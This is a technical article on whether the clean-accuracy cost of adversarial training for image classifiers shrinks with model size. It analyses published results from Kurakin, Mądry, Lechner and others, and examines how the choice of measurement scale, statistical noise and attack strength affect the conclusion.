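# Measuring whether the cost of adversarial robustness shrinks as models grow

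## What a robustness cost is and how it can be expressed

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier answer wrongly, usually without a visible difference to a human. Engineers can train a classifier to withstand such alterations, but it will usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than a model of the same design trained only on ordinary pictures. This extra error is the cost of adversarial robustness. Researchers have measured it at many model sizes, in image classifiers and more recently in language models, and they disagree on whether it is smaller for larger models. Some of the disagreement comes from the experiments, but a good deal of it arises because people use the word "cost" for several different numbers.

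*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an input x that the classifier gets right, it is any valid input that lies within distance ε of x, under a chosen measure of distance, and that the classifier puts in a different class. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within ε.

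### Attack and defence

To find an adversarial example, the attacker searches the allowed neighbourhood of a picture for a point where the model's loss is high, the loss being the number that measures how wrong an answer is and that training tries to lower. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the search in small repeated steps. At each step the attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, moves every pixel a fixed amount that way, and pulls the picture back to the edge of the neighbourhood if it has strayed outside:

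$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, α for the step size, S for the set of allowed changes, and Π for the projection that keeps the change within S. PGD-10 takes ten such steps.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method by writing the whole problem as a minimum over a maximum:

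$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. In practice, adversarial training means running PGD against the current model on each batch of images, then updating the model on the altered images instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained this way against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255 reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack.

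The reliability of a figure like 45.8% depends on the attack used to measure it. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so every robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true one. PGD can fail when a model is extremely confident, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to move in. One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested kept 79.67% accuracy under a PGD variant with that loss, but 41.16% when they switched to a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs.

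Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and differ in the loss they use. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts against robust accuracy if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarial training held up fairly well. For example, the robust accuracy of a model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

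Adversarial training as written above has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y) + \beta \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))\right]$$

where f(X) is the model's output on picture X, Y is the correct label and B(X, ε) is the neighbourhood the attacker may use. The left-hand term is ordinary loss on clean pictures. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the model's output on a picture and its output on the worst nearby picture, and the label plays no part in it. The number β is the robustness weight. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, use λ for a weight that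 multiplies, so a large λ means strong protection in one paper and weak protection in the other. Wu and colleagues also show that ordinary adversarial training is a single setting of a similar dial. Their general loss is the clean loss plus λ times the increase in loss that an attacker can cause; at λ = 1 the clean terms cancel and only the attacked loss remains.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) trained on CIFAR-10. At a weight of 0.1, the model had 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD. At 1.0 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5.0 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, raising the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

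### Two quantities called "the trade-off"

Papers in this field use "the trade-off between robustness and accuracy" to mean two different quantities. The clean cost is the clean accuracy of a standard model, trained on unaltered data with no defence, minus the clean accuracy of a robust model. The clean–robust gap is a single model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study the clean cost in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. After adversarial training at ε = 8/255, the same network had 79.57% clean accuracy and 41.93% robust accuracy, so the clean cost was 12.63 points. The clean–robust gap was 37.64 points for the robust network and 92.20 points for the standard network, even though the standard network had given up no clean accuracy for robustness.

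In the abstract of their conference talk, Zhang and colleagues instead "quantify the trade-off in terms of the gap" between the error on adversarial inputs and the error on ordinary ones, which is the clean–robust gap. Their paper splits robust error into natural error (error on ordinary inputs) plus boundary error, the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Boundary error therefore equals the clean–robust gap.

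The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the ResNet-18 sweep, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5.0 cut the clean–robust gap from 64.78 to 31.08 points. It also lowered clean accuracy by 9.59 points, which raised the clean cost by the same amount regardless of the standard network's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, not between clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Stability is the share of inputs on which no allowed change alters the model's answer, right or wrong, so an untrained model that always gives the same label is perfectly stable. An input counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within ε, so a model with no clean accuracy has no robust accuracy either. This is a good reason to be wary of using the clean–robust gap to measure cost, since the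 gap counts the correct answers that an attacker can still overturn and doesn't measure the accuracy lost to the defence.

### Four ways to express the clean cost

After choosing to measure the clean cost, we still have to choose its units. For example, a standard model might have 90% clean accuracy and a robust model of the same size 80%.

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 90 − 80 | 10 percentage points |
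| Share of accuracy lost | (90 − 80) / 90 | 11.1% |
| Error ratio | 20 / 10 | 2.0 |
| Log-odds gap | ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.8/0.2) | 0.811 |

If a standard model is 90% accurate on clean inputs and a robust model is 80% accurate, the robustness cost is 10 percentage points. This is the number of extra mistakes per hundred inputs, which is useful to someone running the model on a steady stream of images. The share of accuracy lost divides the point difference by the standard model's accuracy, so the two measures are close when the standard model is good. The error ratio divides the robust model's clean error by the standard model's. A ratio of 1 means no cost, and here the ratio is 2. The log-odds gap is the difference between the two models' values of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is accuracy, and these values keep growing as p approaches 100%. The gap equals the log of the error ratio (ln 2 = 0.693)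 plus the log of the ratio of the two accuracies (ln 1.125 = 0.118). The second term is small when both models are accurate, so the gap then behaves much like the error ratio.

Whether a cost exists doesn't depend on which of the four measures is used, but whether it shrank from a pair of small models to a pair of large ones can. This is because the same number of points is a larger share of the standard model's errors when that model is close to perfect.

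### What a comparison across sizes has to settle

Besides choosing a gap and a scale, anyone comparing model sizes has to decide what to keep the same between the standard and robust models, which attack to use, and whether one model per size is enough.

The measured cost can differ by a factor of two depending on which standard model the robust one is compared with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) computed the clean cost of 186 published robust models against several standard references (it subtracts the other way round, so its costs are negative). For 30 robust models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average cost was 17.88 points against the best standard classifier on record, 9.48 against the median one and 8.52 against a standard model of the same architecture. The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the cost of robustness itself,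 but the standard accuracies come from published tables and model collections, so the two models in a pair may differ in training recipe and data. For about half of the 186 robust models, Bunzel had to use a standard model of a related architecture instead.

Models of the same size can also differ in training compute. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than standard training because each update includes a multi-step attack. If a robust and a standard model are matched on size, the robust one therefore uses far more floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual count of training compute). If they are matched on compute, the standard model can train for longer or be larger.

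The test attack affects only measures that include robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so its clean–robust gap is 31.2, 37.3 or 41.5 points depending on the attack. Its clean cost is the same in all three cases. The perturbation limit used in training does affect the clean cost, which in the CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues was 2.56 points at ε = 2/255, 5.66 at 4/255 and 12.63 at 8/255.

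Comparing one model per size can mislead. In the ResNet-18 sweep, clean accuracy ranged from 91% to 82% depending on the robustness weight, so a difference between two sizes may only reflect the weight chosen for each. The alternative is to train several models at each size and compare their trade-off curves (also called Pareto frontiers). Each curve consists of the models that no other model of that size beats on clean or robust accuracy without doing worse on the other.

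### Why the cost need not vanish with more data

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which the clean cost cannot disappear, however much data is available and however large the network is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of a large number d of other features equals ηy plus random noise of variance 1, where η is small, about 3/√d. Each of these weak features barely predicts the label alone, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, and a standard classifier will use that average.

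If an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η, the shift is tiny next to the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, but it is enough to change each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. An attacked input of class +1 then typically has a strong feature pointing to +1 and weak features pointing to −1. An unattacked input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong looks exactly the same, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. If it relies on the weak features, it gets the rare unattacked case (5% of inputs) right and the common attacked case (95%) wrong.

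By the resulting theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%, and at 96% it cannot exceed 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data or a larger network cannot change this bound, because the conflict is in the data distribution. The paper's experiments are partly consistent with this. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST, but as the training set grew, the robust models fell behind the standard one.

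The construction depends on inputs of opposite classes lying within the attacker's reach of each other, which may not be true of photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested four image datasets and reported that several have classes separated by more than the usual attack limits. It also proved that such separation guarantees the existence of a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so on that evidence the trade-off is "not inherent" in real images. Training may still fail to find such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there are problems on which every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and a classifier with 100% clean accuracy is easy to learn.

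Some theory also favors larger models. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) recounts Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy is lost because classifiers are too simple. It proves that if the classifier may take any shape, the best robust decision boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the best standard one, or a constant times ε when that boundary is smooth. The paper describes the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but the 19δ bound covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume smoothly distributed data, while the Tsipras problem includes a feature with only two possible values, and because they bound how far the boundary moves, not how much accuracy is lost. If Nakkiran is right about images, larger networks should lose less accuracy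 on them. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues built, a network of any size that reaches 95% robust accuracy loses nearly 5 points of clean accuracy.

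## ImageNet classifiers in 2016: a cost that fell from 0.8 to 0.6 points

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported early evidence that a larger network loses less clean accuracy under adversarial training. They wrote that earlier work had applied the method only to small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They applied it to Inception v3, a convolutional image network, on ImageNet.

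Their recipe was milder than the one that Mądry and colleagues published a year later. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions, and each of these counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as a clean image. They drew a new limit ε between 0 and 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale) for every image, because networks trained at a single ε resisted only that ε. The attack took one step. The attacker finds the class y_LL that the network considers least likely, computes one gradient, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes that class more probable:

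$$X^{adv} = X - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_X J(X, y_{LL})$$

Here J is the training loss. Kurakin and colleagues trained a standard and a robust version of Inception v3, then did the same for a deeper version with two more Inception blocks, the modules that make up the network. The clean costs below are differences between their published accuracies.

| Model and experiment | Standard | Robust | Clean cost (points) |
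|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, main result | 78.4% | 77.6% | 0.8 |
| Deeper version, main result | 78.7% | 78.1% | 0.6 |
| Inception v3, test against iterative attacks (140,000 steps) | 78.3% | 77.4% | 0.9 |
| Inception v3, comparison of training attacks (90,000 steps) | 76.8% | 76.3% | 0.5 |
| Inception v3, comparison of batch mixtures | 78.2% | 77.6% | 0.6 |

From the top two rows they concluded that the deeper model loses less accuracy on clean images. The choice of scale doesn't matter here, since the error ratio also falls, from 1.037 to 1.028, and so does the log-odds gap, from 0.047 to 0.035. But the accuracy cost fell by 0.2 points, which is a very small change.

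### Is 0.2 points more than noise?

Each accuracy is measured on the same 50,000 validation images, so for a model with accuracy p the standard error is √(p(1−p)/50,000), or about 0.19 points at p = 0.78. A clean cost is the difference between two accuracies, so its standard error is about 0.26 points if their errors are independent. The change in cost between two model sizes involves four accuracies, so its standard error is about 0.37 points under the same assumption. Both costs are probably real, since 0.8 is three standard errors from zero and 0.6 is a little over two, but the 0.2-point drop between them is only about half a standard error.

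The change is also uncertain because Kurakin and colleagues round accuracies to a tenth of a point, so on these particular images it could be anything from 0 to 0.4 points. They also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. On that measure the cost rises instead, from 0.2 points for the base model to 0.3 for the deeper one.

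The independence assumption is too pessimistic, because the four models were tested on the same images. When we subtract the accuracies of a pair of models, the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel, so only the images that exactly one gets right add noise. If these are a share d of the test set, the standard error of a clean cost is about √(d/50,000). Independent models with these accuracies would have d = 34%. Real networks tend to fail on the same hard images, so d should be lower, though Kurakin and colleagues don't report it. A change of 0.2 points would reach two standard errors only if d were at most about 2.5% at each size, assuming that the noise in the two costs is uncorrelated.

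Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Accuracy ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If each of the four Inception models varies by that much, the change in cost has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points, the same size as the change that Kurakin and colleagues reported from one run of each. Picard thinks his ImageNet figure is too low, because all his runs started from the same pretrained weights.

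Adding this 0.2 to the 0.37 would mostly count the same error twice, because most of the variation between seeds is noise from the finite test set, which is already counted in d. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and found that seeds which did well on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. Measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy on the whole population of such images was only 0.033. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate for the whole population was 0.034. Real differences in quality between seeds would add only about 0.07 points to the uncertainty in the change.

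From these numbers, I'd guess the standard error is 0.2 points or slightly more, so the observed change is about one standard error. But Picard and Jordan studied standard training, and adversarial training may be less stable. Some measures of robustness certainly are (*On the Extreme Variance*...).

is how the title of one paper on such a measure begins: *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness, where a mathematical proof takes the place of an attack. That figure concerns robustness and says little about clean accuracy, but it is a reason not to assume that robust networks vary as little as standard ones.

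The lower rows of the table support the same conclusion. Kurakin and colleagues measured the clean cost of the base model four times with the same attack and batch mixture, though not always after the same number of training steps, and got 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 points. This range is twice the difference between the two depths, and one of the four values equals the deeper model's cost. The data are compatible with a cost that falls, stays flat or rises slightly as models grow.

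### Adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy

Adding blocks changes many things about a network at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and trained one standard and one robust model at each width. Clean accuracy kept rising with width. To compare widths, they divided each model's accuracy on adversarial images by its accuracy on clean images, so a ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce accuracy.

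For robust models, the ratio rose consistently with width under one-step attacks and came close to 1 at double width. Under iterative attacks, which take many small steps as PGD does, it mostly rose with width but never came near 1. Standard models had the best ratio at an intermediate width.

The ratio is a version of the clean–robust gap, since 1 minus the ratio is the gap divided by clean accuracy. Like the gap, it doesn't measure the accuracy lost to the defence. Kurakin and colleagues' experiment on batch mixtures, which varied how many of the 32 images in a batch were adversarial, illustrates this. The costs and ratios below are calculated from their accuracies.

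| Adversarial images per batch | Clean accuracy | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under one-step attack, ε = 16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | – | 29.7% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 78.3% | −0.1 | 65.8% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 0.1 | 70.5% | 0.90 |
| 16 | 77.6% | 0.6 | 75.4% | 0.97 |
| 24 | 77.1% | 1.1 | 76.0% | 0.99 |
| 32 | 76.3% | 1.9 | 75.8% | 0.99 |

As the share of adversarial images grows, both the clean cost and the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy rise. When the number of adversarial images increases from 24 to 32, accuracy under attack falls slightly, but clean accuracy falls faster, so the ratio rises from 0.986 to 0.993. A ratio that approaches 1 in wider networks is therefore not evidence that the clean cost is approaching zero.

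The ratio also depends on the attack. At ε = 8, the base robust model had a ratio of 0.96 under the one-step attack it had trained on. Under an iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, a ratio of 0.04, and the standard model's accuracy was 1.8%. Under a second iterative attack, the robust model's accuracy was 23.5% and the standard model's was 26.4%. The robust model thus lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and gained resistance to one-step attacks and almost nothing else. This may be why the loss is so far below the average of 8.52 points that Bunzel found for robust ImageNet models against standard models of the same architecture. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but gained no robustness and could not prevent a significant loss of clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

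### Label leaking

Under a true worst-case attack, the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy cannot exceed 1, because the attacker can choose to leave the image unaltered. Yet Kurakin and colleagues found ratios well above 1 when they trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss on the true label. At ε = 8, their model classified 88.7% of adversarial images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, a ratio of 1.16.

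They call the cause label leaking. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the change, and a single step alters the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the alteration. The effect disappeared with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label. Accuracy under that attack was 73.4% at ε = 8, against 77.3% on clean images. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

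Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST, where an earlier adversarially trained classifier leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images. On ImageNet it was large enough that a defended model could score higher on adversarial images than on clean ones. Training on FGSM examples also reduced clean accuracy by 1.9 points after 90,000 steps, compared with 0.5 for the least-likely-class attack.

### Attacks that flatter wide networks

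A weak attack can also make larger models appear more robust than smaller ones. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained small convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. Under ordinary PGD, with changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 1.0, the network of width 16 was 10.14 points more accurate than the network of width 1. After they corrected two faults in the attack, the advantage fell to 0.41 points.

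One fault is the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein also found in very confident networks. Lee and Chandrakasan restored the gradient by aiming the attack at the network's second most likely class. The other fault comes from components that switch abruptly when the input changes, which makes the gradient at the starting point a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced these components with smooth approximations when computing the gradient.

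Vanishing gradients affected wide networks more. In networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the first correction lowered accuracy under PGD by 3.79 points at width 4 and by 19.62 points at width 16. The corrected attack left the width-4 network with 0.03% accuracy, so the 0.41-point advantage may partly reflect a floor effect, since networks with almost no robustness can't differ by much.

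These networks had standard training, which limits what the result means for robust ones. When Lee and Chandrakasan applied their corrections to an adversarially trained network, its accuracy under PGD fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%. The size of the effect also varied by dataset, and on one of house numbers the widths differed much less to begin with.

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, reached a different conclusion about standard training. They compared ten sizes of each architecture, from too small to fit the training data to far more parameters than needed. They ran PGD, checked it with a tool that detects known attack failures, and added AutoAttack. The larger networks were still more robust. Weak attacks can therefore explain some of the reported robustness advantage of larger standard networks, but probably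 not all of it. None of this affects the clean costs of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

### Five seeds per model

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, did repeat their training runs. In one task, a network identifies which of three hand gestures a person is making to a robot from a camera image. They fine-tuned pretrained networks of six sizes on about 2,000 images at several attack limits, with five seeds per setting, and measured clean accuracy on 459 newly collected images. The table gives the means and standard deviations for standard training and for adversarial training at ε = 2, along with the cost, which is the difference between the two means.

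| Network | Parameters | Standard | Robust (ε = 2) | Clean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24M | 93.5% ± 3.8 | 76.0% ± 2.5 | 17.5 |
| ResNet101 | 43M | 85.9% ± 7.3 | 76.1% ± 2.6 | 9.8 |
| ResNet152 | 58M | 87.2% ± 4.2 | 75.8% ± 4.4 | 11.4 |
| ViT-Small | 22M | 94.1% ± 2.1 | 83.3% ± 4.7 | 10.8 |
| ViT-Base | 86M | 82.3% ± 5.7 | 84.5% ± 4.6 | −2.2 |
| ViT-Large | 304M | 85.9% ± 2.5 | 89.6% ± 3.2 | −3.7 |

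Among the vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, the clean cost falls by 14.5 points from the smallest model to the largest. That is about five times the standard error implied by the spread across seeds, so seed noise can't explain it. Of the 14.5 points, 8.2 come from the standard model getting worse with size and 6.3 from the robust model getting better. Among the ResNets, the robust models' accuracy on clean images hardly changes, and the whole reduction in cost comes from the standard models getting worse. A reduction that comes from the standard model's decline doesn't help someone choosing a model, because they could deploy the smaller standard network instead.

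Lechner and colleagues compared the robust models with the best standard model of any size. Their most accurate robust model, a ViT-Large trained at ε = 1, reached 89.9%, still 4.2 points below the standard ViT-Small. They concluded that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but wrote that larger vision transformers with better training methods "may be able to close the robustness-accuracy gap entirely".

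This extrapolation is based on three sizes of one design, and the results on another of their tasks do not support it. In that task, a network steers a robot from laser range readings, and the training method guarantees that the robot will not drive forward into an obstacle. The networks had 0.36, 1.4, 3.2 and 5.7 million parameters, with five seeds at each size. At the second of three levels of strictness, the clean cost was 6.9, 7.9, 7.8 and 6.7 points, respectively. At the strictest level, it was between 30 and 32 points at every size.

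## Narrow and wide CIFAR-10 networks: one table, several answers

The two Inception networks were too alike for a 0.2-point change in clean cost to mean much. Mądry and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks that differ far more. Both are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, but the wide one has ten times as many filters in most layers. A convolution's number of weights is proportional to the product of its input and output filters, so most layers of the wide network have about a hundred times as many weights.

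They trained each network three times, once on clean images, once on FGSM examples and once on PGD examples. They then measured accuracy on clean images and under both attacks, using ε = 8/255 for both attacks in training and testing.

| Network and training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
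| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The next table compares the PGD-trained networks with the standard ones. All its figures are arithmetic on the accuracies above.

| Measure | Narrow | Wide | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cost (points) | 13.3 | 7.9 | −41% |
| Share of accuracy lost | 14.3% | 8.3% | −42% |
| Error ratio | 2.82 | 2.65 | −6% |
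| Log-odds gap | 1.19 | 1.06 | −11% |
| Clean–robust gap (points) | 35.7 | 41.5 | +16% |

Widening the network removes about 40% of the extra mistakes that PGD training causes on clean images, but it lowers the ratio of PGD-trained to standard-trained error by only 6%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy grows, because the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy rises by 7.9 points and its robust accuracy by only 2.1. Since both accuracies improve, the larger gap does not mean that robustness requires a greater sacrifice in accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues' ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.52 under PGD for the same reason.

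### Why points and ratios diverge

Let e be the clean error rate of the standard network and r the error ratio. The robust network's error rate is then re, and the clean cost in points is

$$C = re - e = (r-1)\,e$$

If adversarial training multiplies the error rate by the same factor r at every size, the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, is a fixed multiple of the standard network's error rate. The drop therefore shrinks whenever the standard network improves, even though r hasn't changed.

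Most of the fall in Mądry and colleagues' networks is of this kind. The standard error rate drops from 7.3% to 4.8%. With r fixed at 2.82, the clean cost of the wide network would have been 1.82 × 4.8 = 8.7 points, so 4.6 of the 5.4 points would have disappeared without any change in the ratio. The fall in r accounts for the other 0.8. (If we change r first and the error rate second, the split is 4.1 and 1.3.)

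Rearranging the same equation gives r = 1 + C/e, which covers the opposite case, where the cost stays constant. If the cost had stayed at 13.3 points while the standard network improved, the error ratio would have risen from 2.82 to 3.77. The ratio falls only if the cost in points shrinks by a larger proportion than the standard error rate does. Here they shrank by similar proportions, 41% and 34%.

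The wide PGD-trained network needed a different accuracy on each scale to keep the cost the same as the narrow network's. It needed 81.9% if the cost is measured in points, 85.8% in log-odds and 86.5% as an error ratio. It reached 87.3%, so the cost shrank on all three scales, but it exceeded the error-ratio threshold by less than a point.

Sampling noise is therefore a problem on some scales but not others. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so if the errors in the four accuracies are independent, the accuracy gap in points fell by almost nine standard errors, the log-odds gap by 1.8, and the logarithm of the error ratio by about one. As with the Inception networks, assuming independence overstates the noise, but Mądry and colleagues give one accuracy per network and no spread across training runs. Their data establish that the gap in points fell but are weak evidence that the error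 ratio did.

For the FGSM-trained networks, the direction of the trend with width depends on the scale. The loss in clean accuracy falls slightly, from 5.3 points in the narrow network to 4.9 in the wide one, while the error ratio rises from 1.73 to 2.02 and the log-odds gap from 0.60 to 0.76. The fall in points is within the noise, and the rise in the ratio is a little over two standard errors. Both networks lost clean accuracy without gaining robustness to PGD, which reduced their accuracy to 0.0%. They were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, another case of label leaking.

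### Removable interactions

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The claim that wide networks lose less accuracy from adversarial training is therefore a claim that the kind of training interacts with width. Psychologists have argued for decades about when such claims still hold if the outcome is measured on a different scale.

The standard reference is Loftus (1978), *On interpretation of interactions*, which uses an imaginary memory experiment. People learn something under one of two conditions and try to recall it after 5 or 20 seconds. The share of correct answers drops more steeply in one condition, but this doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition. Forgetting is a loss of stored information, which the experimenter can't observe, and the share of correct answers need not rise in proportion to the amount stored.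 Loftus drew four curves that could link the two, all rising throughout. The difference in forgetting remains with two of the curves, vanishes with the third and reverses with the fourth.

If we know only that the curve always rises, the only interaction that rescaling cannot remove is a crossover, where the order of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other. For example, if robust networks were less accurate than standard ones at a small size and more accurate at a large size, no order-preserving rescaling could make the two differences equal. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, add that one has to draw the graph twice, with each factor in turn on the horizontal axis, because the lines can cross in one version and not in the other.

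The four clean accuracies don't cross in either version. The standard network is more accurate than the PGD-trained one at both widths (92.7 against 79.4, and 95.2 against 87.3), and the wide network is more accurate than the narrow one under both kinds of training. So a change of scale that keeps the accuracies in order can remove the interaction. For example, if 79.4, 87.3, 92.7 and 95.2 are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the cost of robustness is 2 at both widths. If they are scored 0, 1, 2 and 4, the cost grows from 2 for the narrow network to 3 for the wide one.

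Widening the network raises accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2% with standard training and from 79.4% to 87.3% with PGD training. The cost of robustness shrinks if the second gain is larger than the first, and that depends on the scale. The gains are 2.5 and 7.9 in percentage points and 0.45 and 0.58 in log-odds, so the cost shrinks on both scales. A scale that stretches differences near 100% a little more than log-odds does would make the gains equal, and one that stretches them further would make the cost grow.

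One such scale, and a natural one, is the average number of images per mistake, which is 1 divided by the error rate. The narrow network goes from 13.7 images per mistake with standard training to 4.9 with PGD training, a loss of 8.8. The wide network goes from 20.8 to 7.9, a loss of 13.0, so on this scale the wide network loses more. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the effect of changing scale with travel speeds. Over 100 km, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, though the increase in speed is the same.

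There is also a scale on which the cost is almost exactly equal at the two widths, 1 divided by the seventh root of the error rate, but nobody would have a use for it. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that is hard to understand, and call interpretability the overriding concern. That seems right here. Because an equalising scale exists, the ordering of the four accuracies doesn't settle whether the cost shrinks, but this doesn't mean the cost is really constant.

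*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a quick test for whether an interaction is removable. A table with two factors at two levels each has three effects, one for each factor and one for the interaction, and the smallest always depends on the scale. For these accuracies, the average effect of training is 10.6 points, the average effect of width is 5.2, and the interaction, measured the same way, is 2.7, so the interaction is the smallest and is removable.

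The lines for the two Inception networks don't cross either, so a change of scale can remove their interaction too. The lines do cross for the smallest and largest vision transformers that Lechner and colleagues tested, so no change of scale can remove that interaction, but they cross only because the standard network got worse with size. If larger networks are better under both kinds of training, and the robust network always does worse than the standard one, any interaction will be removable.

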